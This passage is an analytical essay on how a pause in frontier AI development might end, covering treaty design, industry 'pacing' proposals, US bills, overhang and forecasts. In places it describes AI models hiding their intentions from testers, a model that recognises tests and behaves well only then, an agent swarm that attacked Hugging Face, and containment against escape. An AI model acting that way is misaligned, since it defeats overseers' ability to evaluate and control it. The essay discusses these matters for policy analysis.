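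Competition could end a pause much sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty's members would be under heavy pressure to abandon it once an outsider came close to catching up, whatever duration it set.

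### What other treaties say about ending

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, wrote his 2026 paper because people proposing limits on AI had naturally concentrated on the limits themselves. He looked at eight treaty regimes, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how long the treaty lasts and how a country can leave.

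Leaving treaties has mattered a good deal in practice. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal many countries don't accept. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any party end it for everybody with two years' notice, and Japan did so in the 1930s. In 2023, before New START expired, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but didn't formally leave.

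The missing criteria are less surprising than they sound, because nobody expects biological weapons to become acceptable, and the treaty against them doesn't need to say when they would. An AI pause that is meant to end has a different purpose, so the whaling moratorium and the drug regulator's holds are probably closer precedents than most of Finke's eight.

### How Finke grades the possible conditions

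Finke imagines an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met certain conditions. He assumes that they could not switch off each other's chips, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. He judges each possible condition on four qualities, which he ranks. The first is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the danger. The second is the preservation of sovereignty, because governments that can't change course may refuse to sign or may break the agreement later. The third is verifiability, or how easy the condition is to check. The fourth is precedent, because governments are more likely to trust something that has worked in an earlier treaty.

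The order depends on how frightened governments are. Finke assumes governments see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, so accuracy comes first. Less worried governments would care more about keeping control and being able to check on each other.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
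| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Criteria that a later body specifies | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are rough. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. He also rates a run without incidents as medium for accuracy, which looks generous because he says a safe record under the cap is poor evidence of what would happen without it.

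An agreement that sets no condition for ending could still end, because the general law of treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all agree. Any one party could therefore block the ending. Finke sees this veto as partly an advantage, because unanimous consent would be some sign that the danger had fallen.

"Progress in preparedness" gets the only high mark for accuracy, and it covers several different tests. The parties could ask a council of experts whether keeping the cap still made a catastrophe much less likely over, say, the next 25 years, and end the cap if the council said no. (Finke's wording reverses this comparison, apparently by mistake.) They could instead give the council a list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the cap when somebody solved them. Candidates include proving mathematically that a system meets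 its safety requirements, building a capable model that resists determined attempts to misuse it, and explaining a model's output in concepts people can understand.

Governments might also have to file plans for handling mass unemployment and other upheavals. Finke doesn't think any of these would be enough alone. A government could easily disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how much risk to take, and would then resent being bound by its answer.

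Finke avoids turning his grades into numbers, but a crude score could give 3, 2 and 1 points for high, medium and low, and weight the four qualities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in his order. Progress in preparedness then comes first with 23 out of 30, followed by an absence of incidents with 21. Withdrawal after extraordinary events comes last with 17. Finke recommends leaving the criteria to a later body, which could score anywhere from 17 to 29 because nobody can grade criteria that don't exist yet.

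### Five years to agree on the criteria

His recommendation works like this:

- The cap lasts for five years, and the parties use the time to set up an organisation that proposes criteria for relaxing it.
- The criteria have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
- The parties must accept the criteria themselves. If they can't agree after five years, they may agree to extend the cap for another two, or end it.
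- A country can withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, setting a cap first and the conditions for relaxing it afterwards, because AI moves too fast to leave unrestricted in the meantime. Working under the cap would also show how it affects safety research.

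That is a reasonable use of the precedent, but it leaves out a difference in incentives. Companies could keep selling the chemicals during the ozone negotiations, so the governments that wanted action had a reason to hurry. Under an AI cap, the most cautious governments would already have what they wanted, so they would have less reason to hurry. The whaling commission tried something closer to Finke's sequence when it kept its ban in place while members negotiated an inspection scheme for 12 years before giving up.

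Finke says that the agreement should end after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, so a complete deadlock would presumably end the cap without anyone having found that it was safe to do so. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal and wait. Deadlock has had the opposite effect on whaling, where it favours the countries that want the halt to continue. A government that wanted to resume AI development would also have another reason to reject any criteria for lifting the cap, because once the parties had accepted some, the cap would apparently stay until they met them.

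Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the criteria for everyone, so that a small country couldn't hold up the rest. This wouldn't help much with the most likely dispute, between the United States and China, because any useful group would have to include both. Alternatively, the cap could rise by a modest, fixed amount for each year of deadlock. Both sides would then have a reason to agree, because deadlock would raise the cap more than the cautious side wants but less than the impatient side wants.

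The withdrawal clause is also weaker than it looks, because a major signatory that withdrew would already have data centres and could have a training run planned for the day its notice expired. Finke chose a four-month notice period because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for frontier AI, so the signatories would have time to react if an outsider started one. The period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements he cites. Finke would drop the clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

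### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants something milder than any of these. In a September 2026 essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping build their successors. He thought a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

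Amodei called this pacing, and said it did not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is hard to reconcile with the company's June call for a global pause.

Other industry leaders responded warmly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that the frontier needed pacing and promised to give outside evaluators the same access, as quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post that treats the idea as marketing, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too.

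At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Critics mostly asked who would make the companies keep their commitments. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. The industry has also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse. Coordination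 does raise a real antitrust problem, as Alaga and Schuett pointed out three years earlier, but a company could also use the exemption to keep smaller rivals out.

### When could a company speed up again?

A slowdown needs a condition for ending almost as much as a halt does, and the September plan says little about it. By November, Anthropic had put three restrictions on itself that show what such conditions might look like. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes them:

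- **Training.** Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- **Release.** It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has improved the classifiers that detect misuse.
- **Research.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones.

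Only the research restriction has a condition that an outsider could check without much argument. The other two end when Anthropic is satisfied, as OpenAI's pauses did. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that it had waited 14 days or that a classifier had improved, but they could not determine whether the wait was long enough or the classifier good enough, because nobody has set a standard for either.

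The training delay is still a real concession. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Constantin reports that no safety incident forced the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which gives the delay a purpose that the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter lacked.

The research wait is much less impressive. Häggström (2026), a mathematician who wants development to stop, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless. He supposes that self-improving AI might take six more generations of models to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

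Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Over six generations, the waits would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra "year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. The actual gain would be smaller, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait. Since the wait ends after a set number of days, a company could also start using a new model on day 91 even if its evaluators had found something alarming on day 90, unless another rule stopped it.

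### Who could lift a block under the US bills?

Several bills before Congress would give that decision to the government, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares the main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Two of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

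The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would therefore decide when a halt ends, and the developer would have to show that its model deserved approval. A refusal would not need an end date, because the model would stay unreleased until the regulator agreed. Drug companies face a similar rule, but the FDA has to give reasons for its clinical holds and respond by a deadline. Without such duties, an understaffed regulator could delay a safe model for months simply by not reviewing it.

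The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The evaluators would have the legal backing that Karpf finds missing from Amodei's version. The government could tighten or relax those limits based on the evaluators' reports, which makes the Act the closest of the bills to a staged lift. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, companies would set their own pace until the second half of 2028.

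Neither bill would override stronger state laws, so a model the federal regulator had cleared could still be illegal to release in California. Amodei supports this, because he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he otherwise criticizes Amodei's plan. Letting states set stricter rules is a good protection against a lax federal regulator, but it also means a block might have to be lifted more than once, as the 737 MAX grounding was.

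The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. According to Reason's report on the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would normally stay until Congress repealed it, but somebody would have to end the pause, and the new department would be the obvious candidate. Like Three Mile Island's regulators, it would then face an industry waiting for permission and a public that might not want it to grant it.

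## Would an AI pause be lifted too early, or never lifted?

Nobody has yet paused frontier AI development across the whole industry, so people have to guess how such a pause would end. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarised an online debate among people who agreed that AI is dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would help and when to lift it. Some feared that a pause would never end, and others that it would end before anybody had made AI safe.

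### How a pause could become a ban

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in that debate that a pause might last much longer than its supporters intended. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. A government could cause such a delay without announcing a ban, either by making a short pause permanent, as Germany did with its reactors, or by writing rules too strict for anyone to meet.

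His best argument is that if a model might hide its intentions from its testers, developers may be unable for decades to prove it safe. A law that required such proof before development could resume would be like California's condition for new nuclear plants, which reactor builders have no way to meet. People who dislike AI for other reasons, such as job losses, could also keep the pause going after the safety case for it had weakened.

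In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a subtler way for a pause to become permanent. He compares the people deciding to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the restart date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so they choose a later date. Even people whose preferences are consistent could keep delaying. If those in charge are never very old or very ill, they have little personal reason to hurry, and the same is true of their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent endless delay, but he is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with a lot of discretion.

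Barnett's historical examples are weaker than his argument about proof. He saw the 1958 halt on nuclear tests as leading to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground. But the halt collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed, so the example supports people who expect competition to end a pause at least as well as it supports him. He also cites bans on human cloning, but few companies stood to make much money from cloning people.

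He thought sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. Alexander doubted governments would go that far, but pointed out that California had blocked most new housing without a police state, which shows that ordinary regulators can stop a lot if enough voters like the result.

### Should anyone promise that a pause will end?

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition for resuming in mind. He urged them to get that condition written into companies' safety frameworks, and eventually into law.

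Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, replied that nobody should presume a pause will be temporary. He argued that developers might not know how to make the next generation of models safe, and that doing so might be impossible. He wanted them to stay paused unless they could show outside organisations that going further was safe. He said the letter had asked for this, although its text clearly required only a pause of at least six months.

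Others in the debate also wanted restrictions without an end date. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, favoured a long pause because researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable, and will have little time to find out once it exists. David Manheim was more flexible. He wanted indefinite restrictions on each dangerous type of model, which safety experts could relax for one type at a time as they became confident about it, but systems that nobody had rigorously shown to be safe would stay restricted forever.

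Manheim's version resembles the recombinant DNA case, where scientists resumed most experiments but kept a few on hold. After the debate, he accepted Barnett's argument that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still doubted that a policy would survive indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. That may be too optimistic, because people seldom agree that a safety rule is irrelevant, and a legislature can leave one in place by doing nothing.

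Refusing to promise an end is honest, since any date would be a guess about when someone will solve an open problem, but it gives developers nothing to work towards. Hubinger's proposal is a useful compromise. He wanted safety frameworks to leave an explicit gap where the test for the most dangerous models should go, and to let nobody past that point until researchers had invented a good enough test. Everyone would then know what was missing, though not when it would be ready.

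Hubinger was too optimistic about voluntary commitments, though. Aguirre had warned that a company pausing "until" it thinks things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that made it hurry. Anthropic later gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally.

### Would competition end it first?

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, doubted that anyone could establish an effective global pause. In a passage that Alexander quotes, she argued that as countries outside the pause caught up, politicians would come under pressure to lift it quickly, whatever safety researchers had achieved by then.

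Some supporters of a pause plan around this deadline. Alexander describes a "surgical pause", which would start just before AI became dangerous and last slightly less than the leader's head start. If China were two years behind, the West would stop for almost two years. But nobody knows exactly when AI will become dangerous or how big the lead is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, offers a rough way to estimate the deadline. Carlsmith cites research that found the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If a paused leader has *C* times as much computing power as a rival, and the requirement halves every *h* months, the rival catches up after:

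*h* × log₂ *C* months

| Rival's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

These figures assume that the rival gets no more chips and that progress in methods continues at its old pace. A pause could slow that progress, because researchers need computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

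Carlsmith thinks a pause can survive competition. He imagines two countries, each of which sees a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if the other does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, since coming first lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country may therefore prefer to wait as long as it believes the other is waiting.

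This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, or believes in it but suspects the other of cheating. A pause between rivals could therefore be stable for years and then collapse quickly over a rumour.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith mainly argues for being able to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". Making AI safe takes time, and developers may at some point need more time than a race allows. If nobody can slow down then, he writes, the plan amounts to dying. A society can want this ability without wanting to use it yet. About 1,095 employees of frontier AI companies, or 4% of their staff, signed a letter in mid-2026 calling for the ability to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) also distinguishes preparing for a slowdown from choosing one.

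Carlsmith would apply safety standards again at each new level of AI capability. He thinks people are wrong to imagine a pause as one long stop, followed by a solution and a return to racing. Under his proposal, a regulator could approve the next step as well as forbid it, and could relax its standards if projects outside its control were catching up.

He sees this as fairly normal regulation within one country. A developer would submit its safety evidence to an agency that doesn't build AI, much as the FAA certifies planes without making them.

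Approval is much harder between rivals. An international body might have to examine the methods behind an American model to decide whether the model was safe. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, the United States would expect those methods to leak. A leak could also help secret projects and shorten the time a pause could last. Inspectors would learn much less from confirming that a data centre was idle.

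A treaty pause may therefore be much easier to start than to lift. This is probably the best reason to take Barnett's worry seriously, and it applies even if every government involved wants to resume development.

### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate how long a pause should last, counting only the interests of people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within decades if nothing changes. He assumes that safe superintelligence would give them the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Waiting makes the technology safer, but some people die before it arrives.

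In his simplest model of timing, people should wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, which he sets at 1 in 40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The remaining term, *r*, is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a share *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). This gives the following waits:

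| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. Waiting is pointless if research is barely progressing, and a short wait is enough if it is progressing very fast.

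Carlsmith objects that a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, is too high. He uses about 0.75%, which looks right for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With that rate, the formula gives a wait of 8.6 years instead of 3.2 when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. For waits of several decades, the right rate would be higher because people alive today would be older.

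The bigger objection is that the model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* doesn't count future generations. Carlsmith thinks ignoring them in decisions about extinction is a serious moral omission. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that he wouldn't defend this narrow view as the correct one overall. Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight and thinks an ideally coordinated world would wait for several years. But he rejects demands for a formal proof of safety, because wars and engineered pandemics remain possible during a pause.

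Bostrom favours moving quickly until developers have a system that could transform the world, then pausing before they fully deploy it. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn most in the first weeks or months of studying the real system, and to still make fast progress for about another year. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best pause at that stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

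Bostrom is probably right that a late pause would be more useful, but it would also be harder to maintain. Companies would have the strongest reasons to resume at that point, because the system would be nearly ready to sell and, as he notes, the leading developer is only a few months ahead.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

A common objection to pausing is that it could create an overhang, a stock of better hardware and methods that developers can't use until the pause ends. Suppose a law stops large training runs for two years, but researchers keep halving the computing power they need every eight months. After three halvings, the same chips could do the work of eight times as many. If companies had also doubled their stock of chips, the increase would be sixteenfold. The first models trained after the pause might be far more capable than anything people had learned to control,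 whereas gradual progress lets developers find problems in weaker systems first.

The danger of lifting a pause depends on what the pause covers. Karnofsky (2023) warned in *We're Not Ready* that if a ban on large training runs left companies free to improve their methods and buy more hardware, ending it could lead to extraordinarily fast progress and a fiercer international race.

Supporters of a pause can reply that the overhang would be smaller than this. Researchers with less computing power would test fewer ideas, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use. The benefits of extra safety research might also outweigh the harm of a somewhat faster restart. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on a well-enforced pause, and Karnofsky was describing a badly designed one.

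The best reply is that a jump happens only if regulators allow everything again at once. In a staged lift, they would raise the limit gradually and test the new models at each step. The first limit would have to be lower than the one in force before the pause. In the example above, restoring the old limit on computing power would immediately allow an eightfold jump, so regulators would have to set the limit at an eighth of its old level to restart from where development had stopped.

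Suppose regulators then let effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as chips, double every three months. Three doublings would take nine months, but methods would keep improving in the meantime, so clearing the backlog would take longer. After *m* months, regulators would have allowed *m*/3 doublings, and progress would have made 3 + *m*/8 possible. These are equal after about 14 months.

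Belrose thought pressure from rivals would make a gradual lift like this hard. In this example, though, the lift only has to begin before the rival catches up. A leader that doubles every three months would pull away again from a rival that doubles every eight months. Politicians would have to start lifting the pause while they still had a lead, when they may feel the least urgency.

Barnett feared that governments would foresee the jump and keep extending the pause because of it, which would enlarge the overhang further. Setting out the stages in advance would reduce this risk, since governments would then be deciding whether to take the next small step.

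The overhang also affects halts that nobody lifts. As methods improve, people can build increasingly capable models within a fixed limit on computing power. *Deconfusing pauses*, a forum post, argues that a long moratorium would therefore need ever stricter controls. The limit in the example would have to fall by seven-eighths in two years to hold capabilities steady.

### Four differences from earlier halts

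*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect match. Aircraft groundings have the clearest procedure for ending a halt, but AI differs from a grounded aircraft in at least four ways that affect how a pause would end.

**AI systems change more often than aircraft designs.** The FAA could approve one set of changes to the 737 MAX and apply it to every plane. An AI developer may train a new model before anyone has finished testing the old one, and the results may not carry over. The same problem weakened OpenAI's tests of Astra as evidence for restarting its largest training run. The difference is one of degree, since the MAX was itself a modified version of an older plane. Drug regulation is probably a better model for AI, because each new drug needs its own trials.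 An AI pause is therefore more likely to end in repeated approvals than in a single decision that AI is safe.

**Alignment has no accepted tests like aviation's.** In 2023 Hubinger thought testers could reliably measure what a model was able to do, but he wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably test what it would choose to do. David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, disputed the first claim because people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models. Hubinger conceded that he had probably put it too strongly. Developers have run many more alignment tests since then, but there is still no agreed standard for passing them.

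Bostrom models a weak test in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody changes the system between tests, one with a 10% risk passes five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time. Such tests can catch a very dangerous system, but they can't show whether a fairly safe one is safe enough. The gain-of-function pause that began in 2014 ended without a good measure of the risk, so a pause can be lifted without a good test, though the decision then depends more on the judgement of whoever has the power to lift it.

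**A rival can continue.** Airbus kept selling planes while Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded, but Airbus planes didn't have the MAX's fault. A rival that keeps building frontier AI may create the same danger the pause was meant to prevent. Bird flu research is a closer precedent than the MAX, because scientists resumed it country by country and an escaped virus would cross borders. Vermeer found that governing ideas is much harder than governing physical things, so a treaty could probably control chips better than methods. Whaling shows that a halt can survive defectors, but Britain loses little when Norway kills whales, whereas a country that pauses AI could lose its economic and military position.

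**A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.** An aircraft behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but recognises three-quarters of all tests and behaves well in those. It would fail only 5% of tests and have a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row. If it recognised none of them, that chance would be about 1%.

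Regulators could respond by relying less on behavioural tests. Hubinger wanted developers of the most dangerous models to show that they understood how those models worked internally. Containment is another option if the model can't escape. Neither approach has an agreed standard yet, so a regulator that distrusts behavioural tests may have little other basis for deciding whether to lift a pause.

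Without agreed tests, a company can accept a few good results as enough while a cautious official dismisses them as worthless. How an AI pause ends therefore probably depends heavily on who can lift it and what they lose by waiting.

### Three predictions

Bostrom expects the risk of permanence to rise with the scope of the pause. A leading company that pauses alone will resume when a competitor catches up. A government can hold out for longer, and a tightly enforced treaty leaves nowhere for development to continue. The past halts mostly support this ordering, and suggest these predictions:

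| | Lab-initiated pause | Regulator-imposed product halt | Pause by law or treaty in both the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely length | Under three months | Under three months if the company cooperates | More than two years |
| Who writes the criteria | The company | The regulator, with fixes from the company | Politicians, or a body they set up later |
| Direction of any ratchet | New controls, which the company can loosen | Modest conditions, with weak enforcement later | Tighter limits during the pause |
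| Confidence | 85% | 80% | 65% |

OpenAI's 2026 pauses all fit the prediction for lab-initiated pauses. The longest with clear dates held back GPT-6.1 Astra for about seven weeks, until a newer model replaced it. OpenAI set the conditions each time and kept some new controls afterwards. Its ban on internet access during training may last much longer, but training can continue under it. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one company and the prediction was made after the events.

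Anthropic's postponed training run will be a fairer test. If it hasn't started by the end of February 2027, the prediction about length will be wrong. The prediction about who writes the criteria would be wrong if a developer let an outside body decide when it could restart.

**Regulator-imposed product halts.** The clearest AI record so far consists of ten halts on products or on their use of personal data. In eight of them, the company tried to satisfy the regulator and resume. Six of those eight ended within three months: ChatGPT in Italy, Meta in Brazil, DeepSeek in South Korea and Grok in three Asian countries. Meta's pause in Europe and Cruise's suspension in California lasted longer. In the other two halts, the company either denied the regulator's authority or agreed to stop for good.

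Another case is hard to score. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira says the US government banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in June 2026, and welcomes the ban as proof that governments can pause AI. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November. If the ban covered the whole product line, it lasted at most about five months, but it could have lasted more than three.

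The prediction fails if fewer than six of the next ten halts with a cooperative company end within three months. If the true rate is 75%, as in the eight cases so far, at least six will end that quickly about 92% of the time. The stated confidence is below 92% because eight cases are too few to establish the rate. The prediction about the ratchet fails if regulators repeatedly widen halts after the company has complied.

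There is no record of AI pauses, so the prediction that one set by law or treaty would be hard to lift depends on older cases and on what is different about AI. The international whaling halt, California's nuclear law and Switzerland's crop moratorium have all lasted more than 20 years. The problem of sharing secrets would make an AI treaty harder to lift than any of these. Governments could also argue for a long time about whether they had met the conditions that Scher and colleagues propose.

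The main reason for doubt is that companies and governments would be giving up enormous financial gains from AI every month. Alexander also thinks that global treaties usually fail, either because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. The prediction assumes that both countries have signed a treaty or passed laws, but these could still fail to work. A pause in the United States alone would probably be much shorter, since a Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

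The prediction about length would be wrong if either country openly resumed training above the original limit within two years, with or without the other's agreement. The prediction about tightening would be wrong if the pause lasted two years and nobody had lowered the limit or extended it to more kinds of research. The second prediction is less certain, at about 60%, because governments might see that better methods were weakening the limit and still be unable to agree on a new one.
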